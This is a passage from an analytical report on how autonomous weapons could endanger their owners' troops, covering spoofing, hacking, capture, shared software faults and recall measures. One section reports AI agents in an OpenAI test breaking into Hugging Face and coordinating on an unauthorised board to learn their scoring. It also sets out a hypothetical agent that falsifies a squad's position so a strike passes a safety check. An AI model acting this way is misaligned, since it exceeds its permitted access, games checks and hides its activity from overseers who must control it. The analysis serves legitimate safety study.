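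After a review of American programmes in 2014, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, concluded that nearly all the systems his office had tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. Intruders can also cause physical damage. Stuxnet, malicious software that infected an Iranian nuclear site, destroyed centrifuges by making them spin out of control, and in 2015 hackers remotely disabled a Jeep on a highway with its owner's cooperation. However, a centrifuge does not have to recognise anyone, unlike a weapon that must tell friend from enemy. No one is publicly known to have made a weapon attack its owner's troops by hacking it, so that risk is inferred from these cases.

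A soldier could stop some of these attacks by refusing to cooperate. Scharre observes that people who hear "attack friendly forces" over the radio would probably take it for a clumsy enemy trick, and that they could dismiss target coordinates that turned out to be their own base. An autonomous weapon would refuse such an order only if its designers had anticipated that particular order and programmed the weapon to refuse it. They could, for example, store the coordinates of the base as a place it may never attack, but they cannot do this for a squad because nobody knows where it will be next week.

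The main technical defences are encryption and digital signatures, which let a weapon reject commands and updates that do not come from its owner. An enemy who cannot forge a signature may still be able to jam the link. If the weapon has no link after launch, nobody can take it over by radio, which is an advantage of full autonomy. But malicious code on board at launch will still run, and the owners can neither notice its effects nor send a correction.

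Vignard argues that the longer a weapon operates without contact, the longer an adversary has to find and exploit a flaw undetected. This is a greater risk for a ground robot that waits for weeks than for a drone that flies for twenty minutes. A short flight limits the enemy's chances to get in, but he can study the design for years before a particular drone takes off and may already have found a flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used internet software, existed for nearly two and a half years before anyone reported it.

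### Capture and reuse

An enemy can learn about a weapon's software most directly by capturing the weapon. A drone that runs out of power and lands intact may give him the processor, the stored target classes and perhaps the codes that identify friendly troops. How much he can use depends on the damage, on his technical skill and on whether the owners encrypted the contents.

In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone, but how it did so is disputed. An anonymous Iranian engineer quoted by Silicon UK said that Iran had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then supplied false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan. A senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and American officials insisted that no Iranian weapon or technology had brought the aircraft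 down. Experts consulted for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles, and probably many more.

Iran undoubtedly had the RQ-170, but a malfunction could have brought it down. The aircraft was unarmed, so even the Iranian account describes a diversion and a capture, not an attack on American forces. The account is relevant because the engineer claimed that Iran jammed the link first to make the aircraft rely on signals that Iran could falsify. Whether or not this happened in 2011, a weapon designed to work without a link relies on such signals from the start.

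There is better evidence from Ukraine that spoofing can force drones to land. The Institute for the Study of War judged in 2024 that Ukraine could make Shaheds land or push them into Russian or Belarusian airspace, UNITED24 Media reports. The institute's assessment does not show that Ukrainian operators took control of the drones or redirected them at chosen Russian targets. A later Nasha Niva report, *Has Russia switched on a powerful EW-"magnet" in Kaliningrad?*, likewise attributes suspected Russian interference with Ukrainian drones to false coordinates, not to Russia taking control of them.

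Armies learn from the enemy weapons they recover. Night Watch teams search the wreckage of Russian weapons for new ways to jam them. Ukrainian officials say they read the target classes in the Zaporizhzhia drone. If Russian forces did the same with a Ukrainian drone, they could build better decoys or work out which Ukrainian vehicles its software was likely to confuse with Russian ones.

Soldiers on both sides have also reported repairing captured drones and flying them against their former owners. These accounts mostly come from the units involved and concern drones with a human pilot. They show that captured hardware can be reused, but not that anyone has made a captured autonomous weapon select targets for its new owner.

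Autonomy could make reuse easier, however. Flying a captured piloted drone takes a compatible controller and a trained pilot, whereas an autonomous weapon already contains the software that does the pilot's work. If the weapon attacks every soldier in an assigned area, the captor might only have to change the area. If it spares soldiers with the original owner's transponders or markings, the captor would also have to disable that protection.

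The owners can encrypt the software, give each weapon different keys and design the weapon to erase its keys when somebody opens the case. They can also make the weapon destroy itself after a failed mission, which keeps the enemy from studying it. But a self-destruct device adds an explosive to ground that friendly troops may be about to cross, and the Gulf War mines showed how unreliable such devices can be outside a test range.

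### What has happened in combat

The routes lead to different outcomes, and success at one outcome does not imply success at another.

| Route | Weapon fails or wastes its attack | Weapon goes to the wrong place or attacks the wrong object | Weapon attacks its owner's troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positions | Reported in combat | Shown in combat | Unverified claim about one missile |
| Deceived recognition | Decoys in combat use; success against recognition software not public | Civilian tests | Argument only |
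| Intrusion | Shown on industrial machinery and a car | Argument only | Argument only |
| Capture and reuse | Shown in combat | Does not apply | Reported for piloted drones only |

The last column lists no cases, which is some reassurance, but armies have fielded few weapons that could produce one. A Shahed with the wrong position does not search for Russian soldiers to attack, and a jammed quadcopter with a human pilot usually crashes. An attack on a fully autonomous weapon might also leave no evidence for investigators. Its operators would not see the false position or the dummy tank, and would learn only that friendly soldiers had died. Popular Science makes a similar point about sensor errors that never appeared in testing, which soldiers may have no reason to suspect until after the shooting.

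### Why the enemy might wait

An enemy who finds a weakness that lets him make a weapon attack any soldier it meets gains little from exploiting it while only his own troops are in the area. Disabling the weapon would save some of them immediately, but he cannot use the weakness to kill the owners' troops until they arrive.

An enemy may also be able to use a method only once. Vignard describes software attacks that lie dormant in a system until someone triggers them. They rely on a flaw the system's developers do not know about, and become useless once somebody uses or discovers them. The contest over Russian antennas shows how quickly an army can respond to a method it has seen. An enemy therefore has a reason to save his best method for when it will do the most damage.

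The invented figures used earlier can illustrate when an enemy would do better to save a weakness until the troops arrive. In that example, interference adds 3 expected harmful attacks if the troops enter early, and 0.3 if they wait until only two weapons are live. Assume that the weakness has an even chance of still working when the troops arrive, and that using it now would spare the enemy's own side one such attack.

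| When the troops enter | Value of using the weakness now | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Early, with 20 weapons live | 1 | 1.5 |
| Later, with 2 weapons live | 1 | 0.15 |

In this example, the enemy should wait if he expects the troops to advance early, and act at once if he expects them to hold back until most of the weapons are spent. An army that reliably lets its weapons expire before it advances reduces the harm from a hidden weakness and gives the enemy less reason to hide one.

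An enemy who has found a way to turn the weapons on their owner has good reasons not to wait before using it. While he waits, the weapons keep killing his soldiers, and he may lose the position before he can use his method. The army might fix the flaw by chance in a routine update, or somebody might expose it. In 2017 hackers published EternalBlue, an attack tool they had stolen from a government agency that was keeping it for its own use. An enemy who spoofs satellite signals may have no reason to save the method, since both sides already know about it and Ukraine has kept using it successfully night after night.

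No public case shows an enemy finding a weakness in an autonomous weapon and waiting to exploit it until friendly troops arrived. An army should still consider the possibility when it judges how well its weapons perform. If they work well for two weeks over enemy positions, the enemy may have found no way to manipulate them, or he may be waiting to use one. Trials on the army's own ranges cannot show which is true, because an enemy with a hidden method has no reason to use it there.

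The enemy might not need to cause many casualties to justify the wait. Vignard expects that a successful attack of this kind would destroy trust in the weapons, and that an army might ground the whole class while it investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or the enemy. If this happened during an advance, the soldiers would lose the weapons' support just when they had left their own defences. They would also have to deal with any weapons already in the area that nobody could recall.

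## Faults shared by many weapons, and software that exceeds its orders

If one weapon attacks friendly troops, an army has good reason to ground the whole class, because the others run the same software and may be about to make the same mistake. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes many weapons fail at the same time in the same way. Scharre gives a military example that involved no enemy. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software.

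Scharre thinks weapons that select their own targets could all fail in the same way, and calls the worst result "mass fratricide", meaning large numbers of weapons attacking friendly forces. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* had raised the same prospect in 2015. Copies of a program are identical, so they could all make the same mistake. One soldier's mistake can also kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one, because people differ. An autonomous weapon could therefore make fewer mistakes than a soldier on average and still expose the army to a disaster that soldiers would be unlikely to cause.

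Soldiers vary less than this suggests if they have all learned to accept what a screen shows them, as the Patriot crews had. If every operator approves every target the software proposes, an error in the software affects all their attacks, and human approval adds little variety.

Identical weapons may also behave differently because their sensors pick up different things. Of twenty drones approaching a platoon, one may have a clear view of the soldiers' markings while another's camera shows only helmets above a trench. The drones can all fail together only if they share both the fault and the circumstance that triggers it. The first snowfall could be a shared trigger because it changes how every friendly soldier looks to the cameras, and so could a new type of vehicle that reaches all the brigades in the same week.

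### Twenty weapons with the same average risk

Suppose 20 single-use weapons are live during an advance and each has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of attacking friendly troops. Such attacks will average 0.2 per advance, whether or not the weapons share their faults.

If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly five wrong attacks is the number of ways to pick five weapons out of 20 (15,504), multiplied by 0.01⁵ and by 0.99¹⁵. The chance of five or more is about 1.37 in a million, or once in 730,000 advances. If instead a single fault governs all 20 weapons, all of them attack friendly troops once in 100 advances, and none do in the other 99.

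| How the weapons fail | At least one wrong attack | Five or more | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18% | 1 in 730,000 | Practically never |
| Through one shared fault | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| A tenth of the risk is shared, the rest independent | 17% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two software versions, ten weapons each, one possible fault per version | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |

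The third row is probably the most realistic. Only a tenth of the risk in it is shared among the weapons, but that is enough to make five or more wrong attacks about 700 times as likely as in the first row.

An army could also learn less from experience if its weapons share their faults. If errors were independent, the army would almost certainly have seen several wrong attacks after 50 advances and started to investigate. With one shared fault, there is a 61% chance that it would have seen none. In trials, too, twenty drones that fly past friendly soldiers without an error on one clear afternoon may provide only one test of the software, in clear weather.

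Directive 3000.09 covers both the probability and the consequences of failure, but a test of how often one weapon errs measures only the probability. The first two rows of the table have the same probability of failure but very different consequences.

The 20 single-use weapons in the example can make at most 20 wrong attacks. With the same fault, 20 reusable drones carrying four missiles each could make 80.

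Varying the software also makes the worst case rarer. In the last row, half the weapons run a different program, so a fault in one program affects only ten of them, and all twenty go wrong a hundred times less often. But either program could be faulty, so an advance is twice as likely to go wrong at all, and the average number of wrong attacks is still 0.2. A commander might reasonably accept this if the brigade could survive ten wrong attacks but not twenty.

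The row also assumes, optimistically, that the two programs' faults are unrelated. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 programs for the same simulated missile-defence task. In a million tests, programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent, apparently because some parts of the task were hard for everyone. Similarly, two recognition programs trained on the same photographs could both misidentify soldiers in snow if few of the photographs showed them.

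### Normal accidents

A shared fault would matter less if developers could be sure of finding it before the weapons went into use. Scharre doubts that they can, relying on the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. The theory concerns systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody anticipated and which are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before people can respond. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal" in the sense that they are bound to happen eventually, though perhaps rarely, however careful the operators are.

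His standard case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. They could have managed any one of these faults on its own.

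In a group of drones that exchange target data, one drone might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one and pass on its position. The others might then attack without checking, while a failed relay kept the operators from seeing any of it. Scharre compares a person who must approve each attack to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, because waiting for approval keeps one error from leading straight to the next.

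Drones that do not communicate are not coupled in this way, since an error in one does not cause an error in another. But they can still fail together from a shared cause, as the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant did in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power and raised a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which crossed the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. Likewise, an army gains little safety from having twenty separate drones if all of them depend on the same training data.

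Under Perrow's theory, an accident will happen given enough time, but the theory gives no rate, so the accident may not happen during this war. Some organisations have run dangerous systems very safely for decades. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many armies could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons. His doubt seems well founded for the war in Ukraine, where both sides change their drones constantly and expect to lose most of them.

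### CNA's reply

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for CNA, argues that common fears about military AI are a poor guide to what will go wrong. He examines the claims that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell lawful targets from protected people. He concludes that the risk of civilian casualties and fratricide from these concerns is low, because some depend on a general, human-like AI that did not exist when he wrote, and others leave out the planning, rules and supervision that accompany the use of any weapon.

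This reply to Scharre is weaker than it first appears, because Lewis does not examine the fear of a fault shared by many weapons. He still counts fratricide among the "serious and immediate risks" of the technology. His risk factors include the lack of a human operator to override problems and the possibility that a system changes in use and is no longer the one that testers approved.

His stronger argument is that most protection comes from decisions people make long before a weapon fires. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, likewise holds that any analysis of human control should centre on military targeting practice. CNA supports the point with experience from Afghanistan. From 2009 the international force planned operations with more attention to civilians, for example by placing snipers in advance so that troops would be less likely to need artillery or air strikes. Soldiers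 had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment, and civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the mission or increase in friendly casualties. CNA also identifies earlier opportunities to prevent the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, such as setting up corridors for returning aircraft.

Planning of this kind works against shared faults because it does not depend on the weapons' software. Suppose a shared fault would make all 20 weapons attack friendly troops in one advance out of 100, but planners keep those troops out of the weapons' reach in nine advances out of ten. The 20 wrong attacks then happen once in 1,000 advances, even though nobody has found the fault.

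That calculation holds only if planning and software fail for unrelated reasons. If a staff officer enters the wrong boundary and sends it to every weapon, the process meant to prevent a common-mode failure has caused one. CNA's own evidence also shows that good equipment can weaken the process around it. During one period in Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their precise weapons and sharp cameras. CNA attributes this partly to confidence in the drones, which led forces to adopt inadequate targeting procedures.

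### The record since 2018

There is no publicly known case of mass fratricide by autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence against Scharre's argument, because armies have used few such weapons and have seldom sent their own troops among them.

Shared failures are now well documented. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A common-mode failure also occurred in combat in Ukraine, where spoofing diverted about half of the Shahed drones in one attack, by Ukrainian figures. The other half were not diverted, so even a strong common cause did not affect every weapon. The crashed computers merely stopped working, and the diverted drones mostly went off course.

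The USS Gettysburg case supports both arguments. The software problems behind the cruiser's faulty IFF affected the whole fleet, yet no other ship is known to have shot down an American jet because of them. Other crews may have responded differently, as Scharre would expect, or they may never have faced the same situation. The cruiser's crew stopped after firing two missiles, whereas an automatic system with the same data might have continued. But poor training and weak backup, faults in the wider process that Lewis and CNA emphasise, also contributed.

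People can repeat an error too. If the unconfirmed reports from Kuwait are right, one pilot shot down three friendly fighters in a single engagement.

By Kokhanovskyy's account, people had no part in the test near Bakhmut between the launch and the attack, which is a problem for CNA's reply. The studies assume a military with doctrine, trained staff and time to assess its mistakes, but an army short of soldiers may use the weapons without most of these.

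### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Military writers usually use "loss of control" to mean that a weapon malfunctions or that an enemy deceives or hacks it. A paper by the Center for a New American Security (2021), for example, lists "loss of control of the system" alongside unintended engagements as something armies should make less likely. AI safety researchers often use the phrase for a different worry, that a system will work well but pursue its task by means its operators have forbidden.

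A malfunctioning weapon attacks a friendly soldier because it has mistaken him for an enemy, so better recognition would help. But better recognition would not protect him from software that exceeds its orders, which could identify him correctly and endanger him anyway because doing so helped it complete its task.

The best-known story about a weapon whose software exceeded its orders is false. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission to attack, the drone supposedly killed the operator in the simulation. After it was trained not to do this, it supposedly destroyed the communications tower instead. Many news outlets reported the story as a real test. Hamilton then told the society that he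 had misspoken. He said that the story was a "thought experiment" and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he considered the outcome plausible. The story illustrates a badly designed scoring system, but it is not evidence about any drone.

In July 2026, software exceeded its limits in a real incident that did not involve weapons. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that plan their own steps, run other software and work for long periods without a person. Between July 11 and 13, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000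 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI established only on July 20 that its agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The behaviour was widespread, but about 500 of the agents did not take part. It differs from a simple shared fault because the agents could influence each other through the board. The delay matters just as much for weapons, because operators who need a week to learn what their software has done could not stop a munition that flies for nine hours.

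### Why the incident does not transfer directly to munitions

The recognition software on a small attack drone only classifies what the camera shows. It can't plan a sequence of actions, write messages to other drones or look for a way around a rule. It can endanger friendly troops by misclassifying them, which is loss of control in the military sense. The Hugging Face incident gives no reason to think it would recognise them as friends and attack them anyway to achieve a goal.

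A flight controller that learns by trial and error in simulation is a partial exception, because it may find a way to score well that its designers did not intend. A controller that earns points for fast hits might learn to fly in too quickly for a second look at the target. But after training, it can only repeat and combine what it has learned about flying.

The incident would become more relevant if armies let general-purpose agents direct the weapons, and the Pentagon has plans in that direction. Its AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project, Agent Network, to develop agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. In the same month the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize competition for an "orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions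 for many uncrewed vehicles.

The risk such software adds depends on what it can change. If it only translates a spoken order and waits for the commander to confirm the result, its errors would mostly be mistranslations. The danger is greater if it can assign targets, move boundaries and edit the shared map. Suppose a commander tells an agent to destroy a gun position by noon and forbids any strike within 500 metres of friendly troops, but a squad is 300 metres from the gun. The agent could report that the order is impossible, or it could replace the squad's position with an older one from the log so that the strike passes the check. No one has reported an agent doing this with a weapon, but the agents in July also went outside their assigned task, apparently to learn how a check on their work operated.

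One agent in charge of many weapons would also be a shared cause of failure for all of them. An army could buy its drones from four companies so that they share no recognition software, and the agent could still send them all to attack the same wrong place. A single agent would also help the enemy, because its instructions would reach every weapon. Defense One points out that someone who takes over a highly autonomous system only has to alter its high-level instructions.

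## Time limits, boundaries, recall and the handover of ground

Advancing troops are safest if they arrive when none of the weapons is still live. An army can wait for the weapons to go inactive, set timers in advance to shut them off, or order them to stop sooner. It can also leave them live and rely on boundaries, beacons or a human veto to prevent them from attacking its own soldiers.

### Batteries and timers

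A flat battery ends a drone's flight without any clock or signal, so an enemy has little to interfere with. But a drone that lands and waits may be able to attack long after its maximum flight time has passed. Suppose a quadcopter's battery holds 100 watt-hours and its motors draw 200 watts, which gives it half an hour in the air. If it lands after fifteen minutes, it has 50 watt-hours left. With its camera and computer drawing 10 watts, it could wait for up to five hours, depending on how much energy it must save to take off and strike. If a commander waited only half an hour before sending troops in, they could still be attacked for hours afterward.

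A time limit should be based on the drone that lasts longest, not on average endurance. Batteries give less energy in the cold, so a limit that testers measured in winter may be too short in summer.

A self-neutralising timer disables the weapon after a set time, for instance by cutting power to the fuze, without blowing it up. The timer needs a clock that the enemy cannot reach, the right setting, and parts that still work after a hard landing. The mines used in 1991 failed far more often than official rates had suggested.

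If the timer has to act to disarm the weapon, a broken timer leaves it live. Designers can instead make the fuze stay armed only while the timer keeps sending it a signal, so that a broken timer makes the weapon safe. With this design, though, a jolt in flight may disarm a drone on its way to a real target. An army that plans to cross the ground should probably accept that risk, but one that only means to hold its line might not.

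A second, separate cut-off also helps. If 2% of timers fail and ten drones have not attacked when their time runs out, there is an 18% chance that at least one stays live. Adding a second cut-off with the same failure rate lowers the chance to about 0.4%, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. If both are on the same circuit board, one crash may disable both.

As with the Gator mines, the troops also have to know when the timer runs out. If a 45-minute timer starts when the drone arms itself, ten minutes after launch, the drone stays live until 55 minutes after launch. A platoon that counts 45 minutes from launch will arrive ten minutes too early.

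### Boundaries

A geographic boundary is a set of coordinates, stored before launch, enclosing the only area in which the weapon may attack. To apply it, the weapon must determine its own position, which an enemy can falsify by spoofing, and then the target's.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the Swedish software company's account of a winter strike test, explains one way to do this with an ordinary camera. The software identifies the type of vehicle, looks up its real size and compares that with its size in the image. Single frames gave errors of 0.5% to 5%, and averaging over many frames brought the estimate to within one or two metres of the true position. These are the developer's own figures, for conditions in which the software had correctly identified the vehicle.

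If the software misidentifies a vehicle's type, it also misjudges the distance. A vehicle half as long as the type it is mistaken for will seem twice as far away. A small friendly truck 300 metres from the drone could therefore appear to be a larger enemy vehicle at 600 metres, inside the permitted area. The same mistake would then defeat both the recognition and the boundary, just when the troops most need the boundary to protect them.

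The drone may also leave the area while chasing a target. Scaleout's software stores the last known position of a target that has gone out of view, flies the drone there and resumes the attack when it detects the target again. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers about 330 metres in thirty seconds. If the software checks the boundary only when it selects a target, the drone may follow an enemy vehicle into friendly lines, or arrive at the last known position and find a friendly vehicle of the same type. If the software keeps checking until impact, the drone has to break off at the boundary, and enemy drivers may learn to head there.

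Boundaries work best for weapons that cannot move. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, gives the example of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979. It was anchored to the seabed, listened for submarines by sonar and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. Friendly submarines were safe largely because their crews knew where the minefields were and stayed out, so the mine did not have to measure any boundary.

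### The radio link

An order to stop works only if it reaches the weapon, the weapon can verify that it came from the owner, and the electronics can still carry it out. The order needs much less data than live video, which helps under jamming, when capable militaries can still communicate but, as Scharre notes, only with limited bandwidth and range. A weapon with a receiver and no transmitter is harder to locate, but its operators will not know whether the order arrived.

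Designers have to decide what a weapon does when it receives no signal. It could keep attacking until it receives a stop order, but then a lost radio link could leave it attacking after friendly troops arrive. It could instead attack only while its operators keep renewing their permission by radio, in which case losing the link would stop it even if they still wanted it to attack.

| Design | Link works | Enemy jams the link | Enemy imitates a command |
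|---|---|---|---|
| No link after launch | Nobody can stop it | No effect | No effect |
| Attacks until ordered to stop | Operators can stop it | It keeps attacking | A false order stops it early |
| Attacks only while permission continues | Operators can stop it | It stops | A false renewal keeps it live |

The design that depends on continued permission is the safest for troops about to enter the area if the enemy only jams. But it is also the least reliable, because any enemy with a strong enough jammer can switch the weapons off, and armies buy autonomous weapons in large part to avoid that.

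Armies can limit the harm from forged commands by restricting which commands a weapon accepts over its link. If it accepts only a stop command, an enemy who forges one can only disable the weapon. Encryption and single-use codes would keep the enemy from recording a stop command and sending it again later. Forgery becomes far more dangerous to the owner if the link can also assign new targets or extend the time the weapon stays active.

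A weapon can also do something in between stopping and carrying on. Scharre sorts uncrewed vehicles by what they may do after they lose contact:

- A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a person approved beforehand, and does not use lethal force even to defend itself.
- A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited force in self-defence.
- A "fail-deadly" vehicle may find and attack new targets.

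Even a fail-safe vehicle can still endanger advancing troops, because a gun position approved as a target at dawn may be occupied by friendly troops by noon. A fail-dangerous ground robot could shoot at a friendly squad that walks up to see why it has stopped communicating, if its software classifies their approach as an attack.

The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS (Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System), a small munition for finding mobile missile launchers, although it passed its tests. According to CNAS, it could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and attack whatever matched its stored list of targets. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have dealt with this problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

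Scharre thinks that removing the communications link to keep hackers out would be "a strange choice", since malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB drive. Removing the link makes an intrusion somewhat less likely but its possible consequences worse. This is a good answer to the fear of hacking, but in Ukraine jamming is a more pressing reason to leave out the link. A radio that the enemy jams all day adds weight and cost, and if it transmits, it may also reveal where the drone is. An army that never expects to be able to contact its drones after launch may see no point in fitting them with radios.

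### The V2U and ALMA

Russia seems to have made that choice with the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian analysts believe can select its own targets. McAuliffe reports in Salon that examples recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator was in control. Her account relies on Ukrainian examination of enemy wreckage, which is an imperfect source, but it is easier to establish that hardware is missing than what the software was doing.

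She also describes how Russian officials define human control in arms talks. They emphasise the ability to alter or deactivate a weapon, or to set limits such as the types of target it may attack, and do not insist that a person verify each target. A V2U without a radio would meet that definition only before launch, because afterwards nobody could alter or deactivate it. Russian infantry could then rely only on the limits already set and on the battery running out.

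A Swedish demonstration in early 2026 allowed people to intervene during the mission. Scaleout's software ran on a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, under a programme called ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition). According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, in under 320 seconds overall. People had set the mission's parameters, and Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. After somebody pressed a button to start the mission, further human input was optional, but a pilot stood by as a fail-safe.

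Tom's Hardware reports that the mission did not need communications. Scaleout's own *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* makes a slightly narrower claim, that the drone did not depend on "continuous radio links" to adjust its flight path. A standby pilot cannot intervene without some kind of link, so the demonstration probably had one, even though the software did not need it. Any army willing to pay for the receiver can have the same combination. The drone carries on under jamming, as a V2U would, but someone can still call it off if the jamming lifts or the operator gets close enough.

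The demonstration gives less evidence of how such a weapon would behave near friendly troops. Scaleout's report on its separate strike test gives detailed results for finding and following targets but none for sparing friendly vehicles. ALMA's most useful feature for a handover may be its short mission. If every weapon is spent within six minutes of launch, the troops can wait to enter until then, and a failed recall matters much less.

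### Beacons that the troops carry

Advancing troops may be better placed to send a stop signal than a headquarters twenty kilometres back, because even a weak signal may reach weapons close to them. They could carry a beacon that signals any weapon within, say, 300 metres to hold its fire. One beacon could cover a whole platoon, whereas each soldier would need their own IFF equipment.

A beacon protects troops only if the weapon has a receiver for its signal, which a V2U without communications equipment would lack. A squad that separates from the soldier carrying the beacon loses its protection without noticing, as does the whole platoon if the battery dies or the enemy jams the signal. The enemy can also locate the beacon, or capture one and use it for protection until the army changes the codes.

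The army could have the soldiers switch the beacon on only when they reach the edge of the area. That hides them for longer but leaves less time to find out that the beacon isn't working.

### A person who can stop the attack

Scharre cites C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), an American system that protects bases by shooting down incoming rounds, as a sensible division of work between people and software. Its radars identify and track the rounds. Because many of these bases have aircraft overhead, the software also marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, into which the system may not fire. An operator, who does not aim the weapon, checks that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. The US military designed C-RAM after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and Scharre finds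 it easy to see why its designers wanted both the software's check and the operator's.

Software can follow several aircraft at once more precisely than a person can, while a person can react to something the designers did not foresee. But the closed sectors depend on radar coverage of open sky. No sensor can follow every soldier in a wood as well as radar follows aircraft, so an army that copied C-RAM on the ground would have to build its closed sectors from reported positions, which may be minutes old. The two checks are also not fully separate if the operator looks only at tracks drawn by the software, because any aircraft the software missed would not appear on the screen.

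An attack in the Kosovo war shows what a veto requires. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where they expected to find a Serbian radar. One of the crew steered it by remote control, using a picture from an infrared sensor in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon towards an empty field several hundred metres away, where it hit the ground. To spare the church he needed a working link, a clear enough picture, enough time to decide (he had about nine seconds) and somewhere harmless to send the weapon.

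Supervision comes too late when a person needs more time to correct the weapon than the weapon needs to strike. A drone that begins its final run 150 metres from its target at 15 metres per second leaves ten seconds to intervene. An attentive person watching one drone might stop it in that time. Someone watching ten might not be looking at the right screen, and could hardly stop two that dived at once.

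Some weapons leave no usable time for human intervention after release, so the last useful check comes before it. The American CBU-105, an air-dropped munition that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each can select and attack a vehicle by itself within seconds. CNAS points out that supervising every warhead would take 40 operators, so it regards a blanket requirement for supervision as impractical.

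Air defence faces a similar problem. Scharre found that at least 30 countries have defensive systems with modes that fire unless a person intervenes, because a large salvo of rockets or missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. But the crews of these weapons are on the same ship or base, with a wired connection, and can physically disable them, an option that a drone's operators lack once it is over the enemy's treeline.

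Speed is a weaker argument for automatic attacks on infantry. Scharre notes that soldiers on foot move so slowly that asking a person to approve each attack would put a defender at very little disadvantage. An army that lets drones attack people without approval is more likely to do so because of a broken communications link or a shortage of operators than a lack of time.

### Fire control lines

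Armies already use lines and areas on the map to keep their fire off their own troops. In American doctrine, forces may fire into a no-fire area only if the headquarters that set it approves or they need to defend themselves against an enemy inside it. A restrictive fire line lies between two friendly forces that are moving towards each other, and neither may fire across it without coordinating with the other.

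The fire support coordination line usually lies well ahead of the troops. The ground commander who sets the line controls all attacks short of it, because friendly units may be there or may soon arrive. Aircraft and long-range missiles can attack beyond it with less involvement from that commander. Headquarters moves the line forward as the troops advance.

These measures depend on fire stopping soon after the order to stop. When a gun crew receives the order, it stops loading, and its last shell usually lands within a minute or two. If headquarters moves a line at 08:00, the guns can comply almost at once.

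A loitering munition that can search for nine hours, such as the Harpy NG, does not fit this system unless somebody can send it new orders after launch. Suppose a crew launches one at 06:00 to search beyond the coordination line, and at 08:00 headquarters moves the line past the search area. The munition may then spend seven more hours over ground where the commander is supposed to control every attack, but he has not approved its attacks and cannot stop them. A no-fire area stored before launch would protect a fixed site such as a hospital, but not a patrol that sets out at 09:00.

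An autonomous weapon on ground that friendly troops will enter needs a measure closer to the marking of a minefield, with the ground closed to those troops until a stated time. Unlike a no-fire area, which protects soldiers by restricting fire, this measure would restrict their movement, so every unit that might enter has to be told about it, including units from a neighbouring command not involved in the launch.

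### One handover, step by step

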